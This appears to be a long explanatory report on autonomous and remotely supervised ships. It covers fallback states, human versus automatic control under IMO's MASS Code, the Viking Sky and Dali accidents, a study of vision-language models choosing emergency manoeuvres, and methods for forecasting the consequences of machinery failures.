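IMO leaves the choice of fallback states to designers and the authorities that approve the ship. Rødseth and Wennersberg note that a fallback state need not be the option with the lowest risk, as long as the risk is tolerable. Øie recommends that the ship should be able to enter its safe condition after a serious equipment failure, when an external hazard threatens it, or when an operator has not responded within a set time. The last of these triggers follows directly from the allocation rule. Øie also recommends keeping the system that triggers the safe condition separate from the main navigation system, so that one fault does not disable both. Øie made these recommendations for ships with a small crew and a bridge that is sometimes empty, but the reasons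 for them are stronger when nobody is on board.

### Stopping, holding position, anchoring or continuing

Each of the four obvious responses is right in some waters and wrong in others.

| Response | What it needs | Where it can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping and drifting | Open water downwind and down-current | Near a shore, in a traffic lane, or in waves that make a drifting ship roll heavily |
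| Holding position | Power, suitable thrusters and a reliable position signal | In a narrow channel, beside a burning ship, or when the position signal has failed |
| Anchoring | Suitable depth, ground that holds, and working anchor gear | In deep water, over cables or pipelines, or in a storm that makes the anchor drag |
| Continuing | Propulsion, steering and a reliable picture of position and traffic | Towards a crowded harbour, or when faulty sensors have hidden the danger |

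A ship that loses its link to its operators in mid-ocean may do best to continue, because its steering and sensors still work. If it loses its position signal near a reef, continuing could run it aground. Stopping might be better, but only if the wind and current are not carrying it towards the reef.

Fallback states can also fail together if they depend on the same equipment. On a ship with electric propulsion, holding position and continuing both need electrical power, so a blackout removes both. Dropping anchor is a third option. The anchor can fall under its own weight, but something still has to release the brake. If the release uses the same switchboard as the thrusters, the blackout removes that option too.

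A fault that requires an automatic response can also disable that response. IMCA describes a ship on dynamic positioning on which voltage surges spread through the instruments that measured voltage on every switchboard. Protective devices tripped all the generators and thrusters. The same event disabled automatic blackout recovery and manual control of the switchboards, and the ship drifted off station.

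### Choosing a manoeuvre from a camera image

The right response to some hazards depends on what an object means. Most collision-avoidance software treats a buoy with a diver's flag as a small obstacle that the ship can safely pass a few metres away. A mariner knows the flag means there may be people under the water.

In *Foundation models on the bridge*, Christensen, Tufte and colleagues (2025) tested whether vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, could choose a safe short manoeuvre while an operator is taking over. They designed the system around a draft of the MASS Code. After an alert, software takes one picture from a forward camera and marks the water in it. It then draws and numbers up to 15 short, straight paths that stay on the water and clear of other objects. The model chooses either one of these paths or holding position. The vessel then moves at one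 knot until the alert clears or the operator takes over with a joystick.

The model chooses a path from a list and cannot create its own route or change the voyage plan. If it takes too long or gives an invalid answer, the vessel holds position. This limits the harm a wrong answer can do, although the model can still choose a poor path.

The researchers used 40 harbour scenes taken from a small research vessel, ten each showing a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire and a warning sign. They added the fires and signs with an AI image editor. At least 11 people judged the options in each scene, and the researchers compared the system's choices with the judges' consensus.

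The best model chose an acceptable action in 27 of the 40 scenes, by majority vote over three attempts. Always holding position was acceptable in 18 scenes, and always taking the path furthest to starboard in 20. The model's advantage is uncertain because its 95 percent confidence interval, 52 to 80 percent, overlapped with those of both simple rules. Holding position is the most obvious automatic response, but the raters did not find it acceptable in over half of the scenes.

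In simulations of the ten fire scenes, the model's choices moved the vessel an average of 3.5 metres further from the fire after a minute, while keeping course brought it an average of 4.3 metres closer. The results of the model's choices varied widely, from 0.9 metres closer to 19.5 metres further away.

The slower models gained little accuracy for the extra time. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting took 59 seconds and scored 0.87 out of 1 for understanding the scenes, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.83 in under six seconds. Another language model did the scoring. At 12 knots, a ship covers about 185 metres in 30 seconds and 35 metres in under six, so Christensen and colleagues recommend using a model that answers within ten seconds and repeating the assessment.

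They also ran the whole sequence five times on the water, with a diver's flag as the hazard. The handover to a remote operator worked, but the model took about 30 seconds, and a person raised each alert by hand. The trial showed that the parts work together on a real vessel, but it did not show that the system would notice a hazard in time. Diver's flags were the hazard that models missed or misread most often.

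The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may recognise flags more reliably, but that would not fix the system's other limits. It used one forward-facing camera, could not change its choice as the scene developed, and started with the vessel at rest. A loaded cargo ship at full speed may have no safe path it can follow at one knot.

### Viking Sky

On 23 March 2019, the cruise ship Viking Sky nearly ran aground after automatic protection stopped its engines. It was carrying 1,374 people through a storm across Hustadvika, an exposed stretch of the Norwegian coast, with one of its four diesel generators out of service. *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024), the official investigation by the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority, describes what followed in detail.

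The engines' lubricating oil tanks held too little oil. As the ship pitched and rolled, the pipes drawing from the tanks were exposed to air, and the oil pressure fell. At 13:45 the protection systems shut down two generators within seconds of each other.

The ship slowed to less than six knots, so its stabilisers retracted automatically. The largest rolls increased from about 6 degrees to 12, which probably made the oil move about more. The crew restarted one generator at 13:56. Less than three minutes later, it and the only other running generator shut down, and the ship lost propulsion and steering.

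About 1,000 alarms went off in the next ten seconds. The emergency generator restored power to essential equipment within 16 seconds, but it could not drive the propellers. As a fallback, the crew dropped both anchors, each with ten shackles (about 275 metres) of chain. The anchors did not hold in these conditions, and the ship dragged them towards the shore at an average of four knots.

The engineers started adding oil at about 14:12. Restarted engines kept shutting down because the low-pressure alarms were still active. Even after the pressure recovered, someone had to reset the alarm both at the engine and in the control room, in the right order. Both propulsion motors were working by 14:37, 39 minutes after the blackout, when the ship was within its own length of running aground. The first tug and the first rescue helicopter would have arrived too late.

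Porathe uses the accident to argue against automation that leaves people out of the decision. The engines were at risk but not about to break down within seconds, and sheltered water was only half an hour away. Porathe thinks the crew should have been able to delay the shutdown. Porathe wrote before the final report and says all four generators shut down, but NSIA found that only three were in use. This doesn't affect the main point, because the protection stopped every working engine while the wind was pushing the ship towards land.

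It is less clear that deferring the shutdown would have saved the ship. An engine without oil pressure can destroy its bearings and seize, and the crew could not then have restarted it. The protection had twice shut down the generator that later restored propulsion. But one engine's low-pressure alarm at 13:37 had cleared within a minute, so a short delay might have kept the engines running through brief losses of pressure. The sequence of events alone does not show which effect would have been larger.

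The underlying problems were the low oil levels and the design of the tanks. NSIA's simulations indicate that the accident would probably not have happened if the tanks had been filled to the engine manufacturer's highest recommended level. The Norwegian Maritime Authority, in its *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident*, agrees that there was too little oil but does not endorse all of the report's conclusions. Low-level alarms had sounded that morning, but the crew no longer trusted the tank sensors, and a manual check gave levels that they considered normal.

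### Protecting the machine and protecting the ship

The engine protection on Viking Sky worked as intended. It measured oil pressure and prevented damage to the engine, but it had no information about the wind, the shore or the state of the other engines. This kind of protection can prevent damage to a machine without accounting for the consequences for the ship.

Suppose that running an engine for ten more minutes at low oil pressure carries a one-in-three chance of destroying it, at a cost of $3 million. (The figures in this example are invented.) The expected loss is $1 million. In the open sea, stopping the engine may only cause a delay, so stopping is right. Close to shore, stopping it might carry a 5 percent chance of losing a $200 million ship, an expected loss of $10 million. Keeping it running is then better if ten minutes is enough to reach safety. If it isn't, the ship may lose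 the engine and still run aground.

A protective device that measures only oil pressure cannot distinguish these cases. Øie recommends that individual systems report to a master system that monitors the whole ship and starts the move to a safe condition when needed. On Viking Sky, such a system could have linked low oil levels in several engines with the rolling and the nearby coast, and prompted the crew to add oil or change course while the engines were still running. This would probably have been more useful than a choice in the last few seconds about deferring the shutdown.

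When nobody is on board a ship, no one can reset an alarm at the engine. If automatic protection can stop the machinery, the ship or its remote operator must also be able to restart it.

### Manual or automatic disconnection

Drilling units with dynamic positioning face a similar choice, with even less time, when they drift too far from the well and must disconnect the riser. Disconnecting too late can damage the well, while disconnecting unnecessarily stops work, possibly for days. *The Level of Automation in Emergency Quick Disconnect Decision Making* addresses both risks, since more automation could help people who make poor decisions under extreme stress but must not cause more false disconnections.

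Researchers have simulated an incident in which the operator can disconnect manually or let an automatic system do it. A risk model estimates the danger of each option so that the operator can choose the safer one. The researchers compared the options for two operators who behave differently, because the risk of disconnecting manually depends on who decides. *Dynamic probabilistic risk assessment of decision-making in emergencies for complex systems* (2021) describes a method for this type of problem. The method compares the time a decision requires with the time available, and treats the outcomes as probabilities that change as the emergency develops.

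This differs from the allocation rule, which uses a single maximum. Suppose a drilling unit has a real emergency once in ten years, and a fast operator disconnects in time in 90 percent of cases. That gives 0.01 late disconnections a year. An automatic system that succeeds in 99 percent of cases reduces this to 0.001, but it also disconnects falsely once every five years. If the operator never disconnects falsely, automation prevents 0.009 late disconnections a year but adds 0.2 false ones. It is worthwhile only if a late disconnection does more than about 22 times as much harm as a false one.

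With a slower operator who succeeds in only 60 percent of cases, the ratio falls to about five. If a false disconnection costs ten days at the $279,000 a day that Sanchez-Varela and colleagues calculated, automation pays for itself once a late disconnection costs more than about $14 million. With the fast operator, that threshold is about $62 million. The emergency and success rates are invented, but the comparison shows why whether an automatic system is a good choice can depend on the crew.

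The two options can also be combined. The automatic system could start a countdown that ends at the last moment when disconnecting still works, and the operator could cancel it if the alarm is false. Slow reactions would then no longer delay the disconnection, and operators who respond before the countdown ends could prevent some unnecessary disconnections. The remaining danger is that an operator could misread the situation and cancel a disconnection that the unit needs.

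## The case for keeping the decision with a person

An operator who can cancel an automatic response will sometimes cancel one the ship needed. People who favour human control accept that risk. They would let the ship warn its operator, and even act on its own to gain time, but they want a person who is responsible for the ship and understands its condition to decide what happens next.

Much of the industry now expects people to stay involved. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026) describes a shift from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones. Kei is a vice president at ABS, the classification society that is reviewing the plans for an empty bridge on the Polaris ore carrier.

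### Why a person should decide

Designers cannot plan for every situation. If a ship has 20 essential pieces of equipment, 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three can fail together. Each combination can occur in a harbour, a channel or the open sea, in calm weather or a storm. Designers therefore group the cases and plan one response for each group, and some groups will contain a case that the response does not suit. For example, a ship that loses propulsion might be programmed to anchor in a charted area, but a sailing race might be under way there that afternoon. An operator can call the harbour authority and ask where else the ship could go.

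The strength of this argument depends on how well people and software cope with situations that are new to both. People also make mistakes in these situations, and software is getting better at interpreting unfamiliar situations. The argument will weaken if software comes to handle them more reliably than a person ashore with a partial view of the ship.

Autonomous ships also have duties to other people at sea. Under IMO's MASS Code, an autonomous ship has no privileges over conventional ships (paragraph 8.1.1), and its master must still help people in distress (21.2.1). IMO recommends a rescue plan for each ship, rescue equipment that works without a crew, and a way for anyone taken aboard to talk to the remote operations centre.

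Suppose a crewless cargo ship running on its last generator receives a distress call from a fishing boat 11 nautical miles upwind, an hour away. A forecast can estimate how likely the ship is to lose power in the rougher sea, but it can't determine how much risk the ship should take to reach four people in the water, or how much danger to other rescuers is acceptable if the ship ends up drifting.

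Someone must also answer for the result. Paragraph 14.2.1.10 makes the master responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times, whatever the mode of operation. IMO also recommends that companies preserve the master's overriding authority (11.2.3), a long-standing principle that lets a master put safety before the schedule. This authority matters because stopping work is expensive, and a master can stop earlier than software, which stops at the limit the company has set. But a fixed limit protects the ship from a master who gives in to commercial pressure.

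### The 2025 submission on the human element

In March 2025 Germany circulated a draft proposal, *Proposed Amendments to chapter 15 (Human Element) of the MASS Code* (2025), to rewrite the Code's chapter on the people who operate these ships. The listed co-sponsors are the Netherlands, Spain, the United Kingdom, the International Federation of Shipmasters' Associations, the Nautical Institute (a professional body for mariners) and the International Transport Workers' Federation, which represents unions.

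In their draft on manning and training, the sponsors wanted enough qualified people, on board or ashore, to respond effectively to emergencies and system failures. Anyone taking command remotely should first have the time, resources and procedures to become fully familiar with the ship, and companies should not overburden remote operators with too many systems and interfaces. The sponsors do not argue in the draft that people make better decisions than software.

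The sponsors also limit what a person ashore should decide. If the flag state, the country where the ship is registered, has determined that someone must do a task on board, such as work or rescue in an enclosed space, a remote operator should not be the one to confirm that the task is safe. Their explanatory notes add that remote operators must not perform safety-critical duties while the ship's connection is degraded. At those times, either someone on board would have to decide or the ship would have to respond automatically, so even this proposal leaves room for automation.

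Much of the wording reappears in the Code that IMO adopted a year later. The Code also helps operators by adding that a master who takes command should have time to establish situation awareness as well as get to know the ship (14.2.1.15). But its chapter on manning has no counterpart to the sentences on overburdened operators and degraded connections. Instead, an annex on approval recommends that designers document how they divide tasks between people and software, so that flag states can evaluate the expected workload.

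### What the Code recommends

The table lists the main provisions on human control and what each leaves to designers and flag states.

| Paragraph | What should be in place | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| 8.7.2 | Crew and remote operators are always able and prepared to take over from autonomous functions | Whether an operator may do other work in the meantime |
| 8.7.3, 14.2.1.10–15 | One human master is responsible at any given time and can intervene | Whether one master may have several ships |
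| 8.7.4 | Operators have ample time and sufficient information to understand the situation and take control | How long "ample" is |
| 10.7 | Operators can check what the software is doing and override it in time to minimise risk | How much time that is |
| 13.3.3 | Alerts let operators understand the consequences of the situation and choose an action | How to calculate the consequences |
| 16.5 | Operators can override the navigation system immediately, by simple means that are independent of it | How an operator can tell whether overriding will help |
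| 18.2.4 | Operators know the state of the link, which systems they can control and from where, and when the ship or the centre is outside the operational envelope | How much warning they get before the ship leaves the envelope |

Paragraphs 8.7.2 and 8.7.4 are hard to satisfy together. An operator who is always prepared to take over should need little time, but an operator supervising three ships may need a lot. The two provisions are compatible if the ship can automatically keep itself safe until the operator is ready to make a decision, as Rødseth and Wennersberg's rule requires. Their example of a sleeping crew that gets 20 minutes' warning is harder to reconcile with 8.7.2. Under that paragraph, people are also expected to take over "without risk to the outcome of the task", which few real takeovers could achieve.

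The immediate override in 16.5 applies only to navigation. It would not have helped the crew of Viking Sky, whose engines stopped because of their own protection systems. For machinery, operators would depend on the general provisions in 8.7.1 and 10.7, which do not require an override to be immediate or independent of the system it overrides.

An override from shore also needs a working link. If the link is down and nobody is on board, the ship can only follow decisions that people made earlier, such as the voyage plan. IMO recommends that the navigation system be unable to use or change the plan until the master has approved it and verified that it is correct (16.4.1.1). The ship may still avoid other vessels by itself and stray from the route within set limits. This division of work is sensible because the master can study the route before departure and check that there is always somewhere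 to anchor or hold position, while the ship handles manoeuvres that cannot wait.

A master ashore has nobody on board to send to the engine room (14.2.1.12) and depends on what the sensors and alerts show.

### Alerts that explain consequences

Paragraph 13.3.3 may be the most important in the Code for that master. Under it, alerts should give operators enough information "to sufficiently understand the consequences of the situation" and determine appropriate actions. This principle applies to every ship and centre under the Code.

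An alarm that reads "generator 1, cooling water temperature high" identifies a machine and a measurement, but not the consequences for the ship. To decide whether to carry on, the master may need to know that the generator will probably shut down within 20 minutes, that the ship will then manage only 6 knots, and that the current in the channel ahead runs at 5 knots. Otherwise, the master would have to work this out while the generator overheats.

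Under paragraph 13.3.3, the test of a good alert is whether the operator understands it. Sending more data ashore is not enough to meet that test. If an operator misjudges a failure because the alert did not explain it, the design is at least partly at fault.

Some alerts also have to describe events that have not happened yet. Paragraph 13.4.1 calls for an alert when an equipment failure affects the ship's autonomous or remote functions or significantly increases the risk, and gives loss of redundancy as an example. A ship can usually carry on after losing redundancy, so an alert that meets both paragraphs has to describe the effect of the next failure, which a consequence analysis calculates.

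A loss-of-redundancy alert differs from a consequence analysis warning because it follows an equipment failure, whereas rising wind alone can trigger the warning. Paragraph 13.4.1 also calls for an alert when a critical system is about to exceed its design limits, but thrusters can be well within their design limits when the weather has already used up the ship's reserve.

IMO's Code comes closest to recommending such a calculation when it covers stability, the ship's ability to stay upright. A control system should continuously assess the stability of the undamaged ship, detect existing or predictable stability failures, raise alerts and suggest remedies (19.2.2). After flooding, the system should identify the affected compartments and help the operator judge whether the ship will survive. The Code contains nothing this specific for power, propulsion or steering. Even for stability, it does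 not explicitly call for calculating in advance what would happen if a given compartment flooded.

### What the Code leaves open

The Code sets no takeover time, no maximum number of ships per operator and no general method for calculating the consequences of a failure. This is partly deliberate, because IMO wrote it as a goal-based code, which sets aims and lets designers propose ways to meet them. A takeover time short enough for a ship near a harbour wall would be needlessly short in mid-ocean. But without any figure, one flag state could accept two minutes as ample while another insists on ten.

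The number of ships is also a matter for flag states. Each ship needs a document that sets the minimum safe manning at the centre that operates it. A centre with several ships also needs a plan for watchkeeping and other tasks, which every flag state that issued one of those documents must approve (5.9.4). Adding a second ship to a centre approved for one may mean reviewing the assumptions behind the approval (6.4.2). These provisions make governments consider an operator's workload, but they set no limit.

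A ship may have only one master at a time, but the Code does not settle whether the same person may be master of several ships at once. According to Germany's draft, an IMO joint working group supported the idea in principle, but nobody had yet discussed the conditions in detail. The sponsors proposed keeping the existing manning principles for now and studying the question once the voluntary code was in use.

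When an emergency alarm sounds, dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship until the emergency is over (13.4.3). If the master is also responsible for two other ships, someone else may have to take command of them and will need time to become familiar with both. A centre that shares one master among three ships therefore needs to have a second qualified master available.

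Classification societies can write more specific rules, such as DNV's on consequence analysis for dynamic positioning, and a surveyor can test a ship against them. Those rules suit dynamic positioning because the ship has one clear task, to stay in place. For a ship under way, a classification society would first have to define what the ship must still be able to do after a failure, and that would change along the route.

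### From a voluntary code to a binding one

IMO (2026) describes the Code as the result of nearly a decade of discussions, legal work and trials at sea. Its Maritime Safety Committee adopted the Code at its session of 13 to 22 May 2026, and it took effect on 1 July. Countries may test the Code but do not have to apply it. Ships that follow it must still comply with binding treaties such as the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS).

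The next step is an experience-building phase, in which IMO will collect information on how the Code works in practice. In May the working group ran out of time to discuss a framework for this phase, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). A working group is due to draw up the framework and a reporting template at the committee's next session, tentatively scheduled for 14 to 18 December 2026. As of early December 2026, governments and companies therefore still have no agreed format for reporting their experience.

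IMO plans to develop the binding code in 2028 and adopt it by 1 July 2030, so that it can enter into force on 1 January 2032. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036. According to DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026), IMO can adopt the binding code before the experience-building phase is complete. That would reduce the risk of delay, but IMO could then be setting rules on human control before there is much evidence about how operators perform.

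The committee has already postponed some of the relevant questions. It moved a Saudi Arabian proposal on human-automation interaction to the experience-building phase. One delegation argued that there was too little experience to decide whether a remote centre could count as an extension of the bridge, but the adopted Code lets flag states treat it as one (14.1.3). The Cook Islands thought the draft took too little account of the human element.

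### Responsibility without control

The main objection to keeping a person in charge is that they may have authority they cannot use in practice. A master is responsible at all times, including the minutes before they understand an alert. Suppose a ship blacks out and the master ashore has four minutes to respond but needs six to understand what has happened. The master can accept the ship's automatic response without checking it or override it blindly, and must answer for the result either way. The company can then blame the master for a design that allowed too little time. The provision on becoming familiar with a ship before taking command does not help, because this master is already in command.

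An operator who can override the automatic response can correct it when it is wrong, but can also make the outcome worse by overriding it when it is right. Suppose the automatic response is right in 90 percent of failures. The table compares two operators in this case, using invented figures.

| Who decides | Wrong responses corrected | Right responses overridden | Good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
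| Ship alone | None | None | 90% |
| Operator with enough time | 80% | 5% | 93.5% |
| Rushed operator | 40% | 15% | 80.5% |

Human control helps only when *e* × *d* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the share of automatic responses that are wrong, *d* is the share of those that the operator corrects, and *f* is the share of right responses that the operator overrides. If the automatic response were right 99 percent of the time, even the operator with enough time would have to override fewer than about 0.8 percent of the right responses to help.

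The same formula supports keeping the decision with a person in situations the designers did not anticipate. If the automatic response is right only half of the time in such cases, even the rushed operator raises the share of good outcomes from 50 to 62.5 percent. But the operator has to recognise an unusual case quickly enough to treat it differently.

Defenders of human control can reply that a design with a four-minute deadline and a six-minute takeover does not meet the Code, because the operator does not have ample time. Much of the blame should therefore fall on the designer, the company and the flag state that approved the ship. IMO recommends storing operational data for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct what the ship and its software did (9.10). An investigator could then compare the time of the alert with the response deadline. But as long as "ample" has no agreed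 meaning, a company can argue that four minutes was enough.

Changing who is liable would address another part of the objection. The Code already recommends that organisations that develop, deploy or operate the software have ways to ensure accountability, and that auditors be able to trace the software to those organisations (10.5). IMO records that one state at the May session wanted the preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for more autonomous ships. Strict liability would let victims claim compensation without proving fault. The Code contains no such rule, and compensation would not settle whether a master could still be prosecuted or lose a licence.

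A more practical reply is to have the master decide earlier. Four minutes after a blackout may be too late, but if the first generator fails an hour before, the master has time to slow down, wait for a tug or choose a route with more room. The master can also check which fallback states would still work if the second generator failed, and authorize the ship to use them without asking. The master then has a real decision to make, if the alert arrives early and describes the consequences correctly. When a failure comes without warning, the ship still has to act alone, and the master can fairly be held responsible only for whether the voyage plan left it enough room to do so.

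## Can the consequences of a failure be forecast for a ship under way?

A master who decides in advance which fallback states a ship may use has to know what the next failure would lead to. For a ship holding position beside a platform, software can forecast this by checking whether the remaining thrusters would keep it there. The forecast is harder for a ship under way, because if its engine stops, the outcome depends on where the wind and current take it, what lies in that direction, whether other ships are near, and whether the engine restarts in time.

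The dynamic positioning test also gives only a yes or a no. In *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), its report on an accident in Baltimore, the US National Transportation Safety Board notes that large, efficient cargo ships usually have one rudder and one engine driving the propeller. With no second engine to take over and the wind blowing towards land, such a ship would fail a yes-or-no test and set off the alarm ten miles from the shore as well as half a mile from it. To choose between those two positions, the master needs a graded forecast that estimates how long the ship has, how likely it is to recover in that time, and how bad the outcome would be if it does not.

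### Drifting towards a shore

Suppose a ship loses propulsion and drifts at 2 knots towards a shore 1.5 nautical miles away, which it will reach in 45 minutes. Suppose also that restart times follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 minutes, so the chance of a restart in the next minute stays the same however long the engineers have been trying. The chance that the engine is still stopped after *t* minutes is then e^(−*t*/20), which is about 11 percent at 45 minutes. If the ship started 1 nautical mile from shore, it would have only 30 minutes, and the chance would be about 22 percent.

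Anchoring lowers the chance of grounding. If it takes ten minutes, the response deadline for the ship 1.5 miles out is 35 minutes after the failure. The engine will still be stopped then in about 17 percent of cases. If the anchor holds four times out of five, that chance falls from 11 percent to about 2 percent for this ship.

The exponential assumption is convenient but doubtful. According to the NTSB, recovering from a blackout can take minutes to days, depending on the cause and the equipment, parts and expertise available. Suppose instead that 90 percent of failures are simple, with a mean restart time of 10 minutes, and the other 10 percent are serious, with a mean of 110 minutes. The overall mean is still 20 minutes, but the forecast changes.

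| Distance from shore | Time to drift ashore | No restart in time, one type of failure | No restart in time, simple and serious failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mile | 30 minutes | 22% | 12% |
| 1.5 miles | 45 minutes | 11% | 8% |
| 3 miles | 90 minutes | 1% | 4% |

Extra distance helps less when some failures are minor and others serious, because a serious fault may last longer than any reasonable amount of sea room allows. After 30 minutes without a restart, the chance that the fault is serious has risen from 10 to 63 percent, so the operator should already be calling a tug and preparing the anchor.

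### Simulating the drift

The drift speed is also a forecast. A simulation starts with the ship's position, heading and speed at the moment of failure. It then calculates the ship's movement under the forces of wind, waves and current in small time steps, until the ship reaches shallow water or another hazard.

A position that is fairly safe at noon can be dangerous by evening because the wind and current change. Suppose a 30-knot onshore wind pushes the example ship at 4 percent of the wind speed, or 1.2 knots, and an onshore current adds 0.8 knots. If the tide turns and the current runs offshore at the same speed, the ship drifts at 0.4 knots and has 3 hours 45 minutes. If the wind rises to 40 knots before the tide turns, the ship has about 37 minutes.

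Nobody knows these inputs exactly, so a careful forecaster repeats the simulation with many combinations of them. If the drift speed could be between 1.5 and 3 knots, the ship has 30 to 60 minutes to restart, and the chance that it fails to restart in time is between 5 and 22 percent. Few measurements of real ships adrift exist, so that range is hard to narrow.

### Four minutes in Baltimore

The container ship Dali had far less time. On 26 March 2024 it was leaving Baltimore at night at 8.9 knots when a loose signal wire caused a breaker to open and cut its low-voltage power. The bow was about 3,200 feet (975 metres) from the Francis Scott Key Bridge. The ship struck one of the piers 4 minutes and 9 seconds later, and the bridge collapsed, killing six highway workers.

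The main engine shut down eight seconds after the blackout because its cooling pumps had lost power. An electrician restored the low-voltage supply after 58 seconds, but the engine needed a manual restart and stayed off for the rest of the voyage. Just over two minutes after the first blackout, the power failed again because a pump that supplied fuel to the generators had not restarted automatically.

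The Dali covered that distance in four minutes because it still had most of its speed. A ship drifting at 2 knots would have taken about 16 minutes, so a simulation that starts with the ship stopped would badly overestimate the time available. Even with the 20-minute mean restart time from the example, the chance of restarting the engine before impact would have been only about 19 percent.

The ship's direction was also hard to predict. It was within one degree of the channel's course when it lost power, and a straight projection would have kept it in the channel. But it was passing the mouth of a second dredged channel to starboard, so the shallower bank to port pushed the bow away with no bank on the other side to counter it. The NTSB thinks this effect and the ship's existing slight turn swung it towards the pier, which stood 200 feet outside the channel. A forecast for a harbour therefore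 needs to model the shape of the seabed as well as wind and current.

None of the usual remedies could work in time. The nearest tug was 3.5 miles away and needed 16 minutes to arrive. About two minutes before the impact, the pilot ordered an anchor dropped, but even an immediate release would probably not have slowed or turned the ship enough. The crew regained the rudder, but it had little effect without the propeller pushing water past it. The bow thruster was off, and it was not effective above 5 knots anyway.

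Much of this was predictable before the blackout. A simple check along the route could have shown that the ship would have no adequate fallback state if propulsion failed on the approach to the bridge. Because four minutes was too short for any new plan, the master and pilots would have had to act on that finding before the approach, for example by keeping an escort tug.

Loss of power causes only a small share of bridge strikes. The NTSB examined US Coast Guard reports of 328 bridge strikes by large ocean-going vessels from 2002 to 2023. Fifteen cited a loss of power or propulsion and three a steering problem, while 79 gave no known cause. Misjudged clearance and poor manoeuvring were more common causes. Even a perfect forecast of machinery failures would therefore not prevent most bridge strikes, though the Dali accident shows how severe those caused by such failures can be.

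### Routes with room to recover

A ship can use a drift forecast to choose a route that leaves time to restart or anchor. In the example, sailing 1.5 miles offshore instead of 1 mile halves the chance of drifting ashore. If the ship changes course gradually over two miles at each end, the detour adds about 40 seconds at 12 knots.

Distance alone is a poor guide, though. On a steep coast, the water may be too deep to anchor until the ship is within 300 metres of the rocks. A ship drifting at 2 knots would cover that distance in five minutes, so if anchoring takes ten, it would hit the rocks first. A route closer to a gently sloping beach could be safer.

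Blindheim's thesis *Risk-aware decision-making and control of autonomous ships* includes a 2021 paper with Gros and Johansen that applies model predictive control to ship emergencies. This controller calculates the best series of actions over a limited period ahead, carries out the first, and recalculates with new measurements. It suits a ship near land because the best way out changes as the ship moves and the wind shifts.

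The controller needs a way to weigh danger against time and fuel. In *Risk-based supervisory control for autonomous ship navigation*, Blindheim, Johansen and Utne (2023) convert the results of a qualitative risk analysis into a numerical problem that a controller can solve. They still see a need for human supervisors, for example in a remote operations centre.

The plan can also include the machinery. *Autonomous Machinery Management for Supervisory Risk Control Using Particle Swarm Optimization* (Blindheim, Rokseth and Johansen, 2023) studies how a ship could manage its machinery automatically with risk in mind. A more reliable set-up usually burns more fuel. Suppose that running a second generator costs $50 an hour and cuts the chance of losing propulsion from one in 2,000 to one in 10,000 per hour. If each loss has an 11 percent chance of causing a $20 million grounding, the second generator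 prevents about $880 of expected damage an hour. In mid-ocean, where the ship could drift for a day without hitting anything, running it would mostly waste fuel.

### Updating the risk during a voyage

The chance of a failure also changes during a voyage. *Towards supervisory risk control of autonomous ships* (Utne, Rokseth and colleagues, 2020) outlines a framework for online risk models, which recalculate risk while the ship is operating. *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships* (Johansen and Utne, 2022) builds such models in two stages. A hazard analysis first identifies unsafe control actions and how they could arise. A Bayesian belief network then links the causes and effects and updates their probabilities as new evidence arrives. The resulting measure of risk helps a supervisory controller decide how to run the ship.

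Take a ship on its last generator, which has a one in 1,000 chance of stopping in the next hour. (The figures are invented.) A high cooling-water temperature precedes 80 percent of stoppages but also appears in 1 percent of ordinary hours. When the warning appears, the chance of a stoppage rises to

0.8 × 0.001 / (0.8 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 7.4 percent.

In the drift example, if the ship is 1.5 miles from shore, its chance of losing power and drifting ashore has risen from about 0.01 percent to 0.8 percent. That increase could justify turning away from the coast before the generator stops.

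The result depends heavily on the sensor. If false warnings appear in 5 percent of ordinary hours, a warning raises the chance of a stoppage to only 1.6 percent. The Dali's monitoring system gave no warning before the first blackout, so live machinery data would not have raised the estimate. The ship's position would still have shown how little time it had.

### Ranking the worst outcomes at the design stage

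Designers need some forecast of a failure's consequences before there is a ship to collect data from. The European Maritime Safety Agency commissioned the Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) for this purpose. *The Risk-Based Assessment Tool (RBAT) method description* (Kvinnesland, Hoem and colleagues, 2024) sets out its 19-step procedure.

Analysts take one function at a time, such as giving manoeuvring commands, and consider how it could go wrong. They use eight guidewords, including "not provided", "too much/too little" and "stops too soon". They then describe the worst foreseeable outcome if nothing stops the failure from developing, and rank its severity from negligible to catastrophic. For harm to people, negligible means a single minor injury and catastrophic means more than one death.

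RBAT deliberately leaves out the probability of the initial failure, because it is so hard to estimate for faults in design and software. The risk level depends on three other things:

- **Severity** is the rank of the worst outcome, after allowing for restrictions such as a speed limit.
- **Exposure** is low if the hazard is present for less than 1 percent of that phase of the voyage, medium up to 10 percent, and high above that.
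- **Mitigation** rises by one level for each independent measure that could prevent the loss, whatever caused the failure.

One worst case is not enough to forecast the consequences of a failure on a moving ship. For example, a 5-knot speed limit in harbour reduces the expected outcome of hitting another ship from deaths to injuries, but hitting a small boat at that speed could still kill several people. Kayaks and similar craft are less common than ships, but they may not appear on radar, so fewer safeguards would detect them. The remaining risk can therefore be higher for hitting a kayak than for hitting a ship, even though a collision between ships has the worse outcome in principle.

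The method grades risk only coarsely. A ship that spends 2 percent of its harbour approach near rocks gets the same exposure level as one that spends 9 percent there. The ranking is also made at the design stage, so it cannot include the actual wind on a given voyage. The method is better suited to finding which failures need another safeguard than to helping an operator judge how close to the shore a ship can go.

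### The Kristiansund study

*Risk-Informed Path Planning* (Gezer, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) combines a Bayesian network with a route planner. The researchers tested the combination in a simulated entry to the harbour of Kristiansund, Norway, through a narrow passage with shallow water on both sides. They cite earlier work by Parhizkar, Utne and Vinnem, among other sources, for the principle that online risk analysis must keep pace with the ship and use its observations.

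For each point on a possible route, the network estimates the chance of collision and grounding if the ship passes there on a given heading at a given time. Its inputs include the depth, the distance to the shore, the traffic, the weather and sea conditions, and how closely and how soon another ship will pass. It also accounts for whether the ship could still avoid the accident by other means, and whether rescue resources are available to limit the harm. The network then outputs a probability for each of five severity levels.

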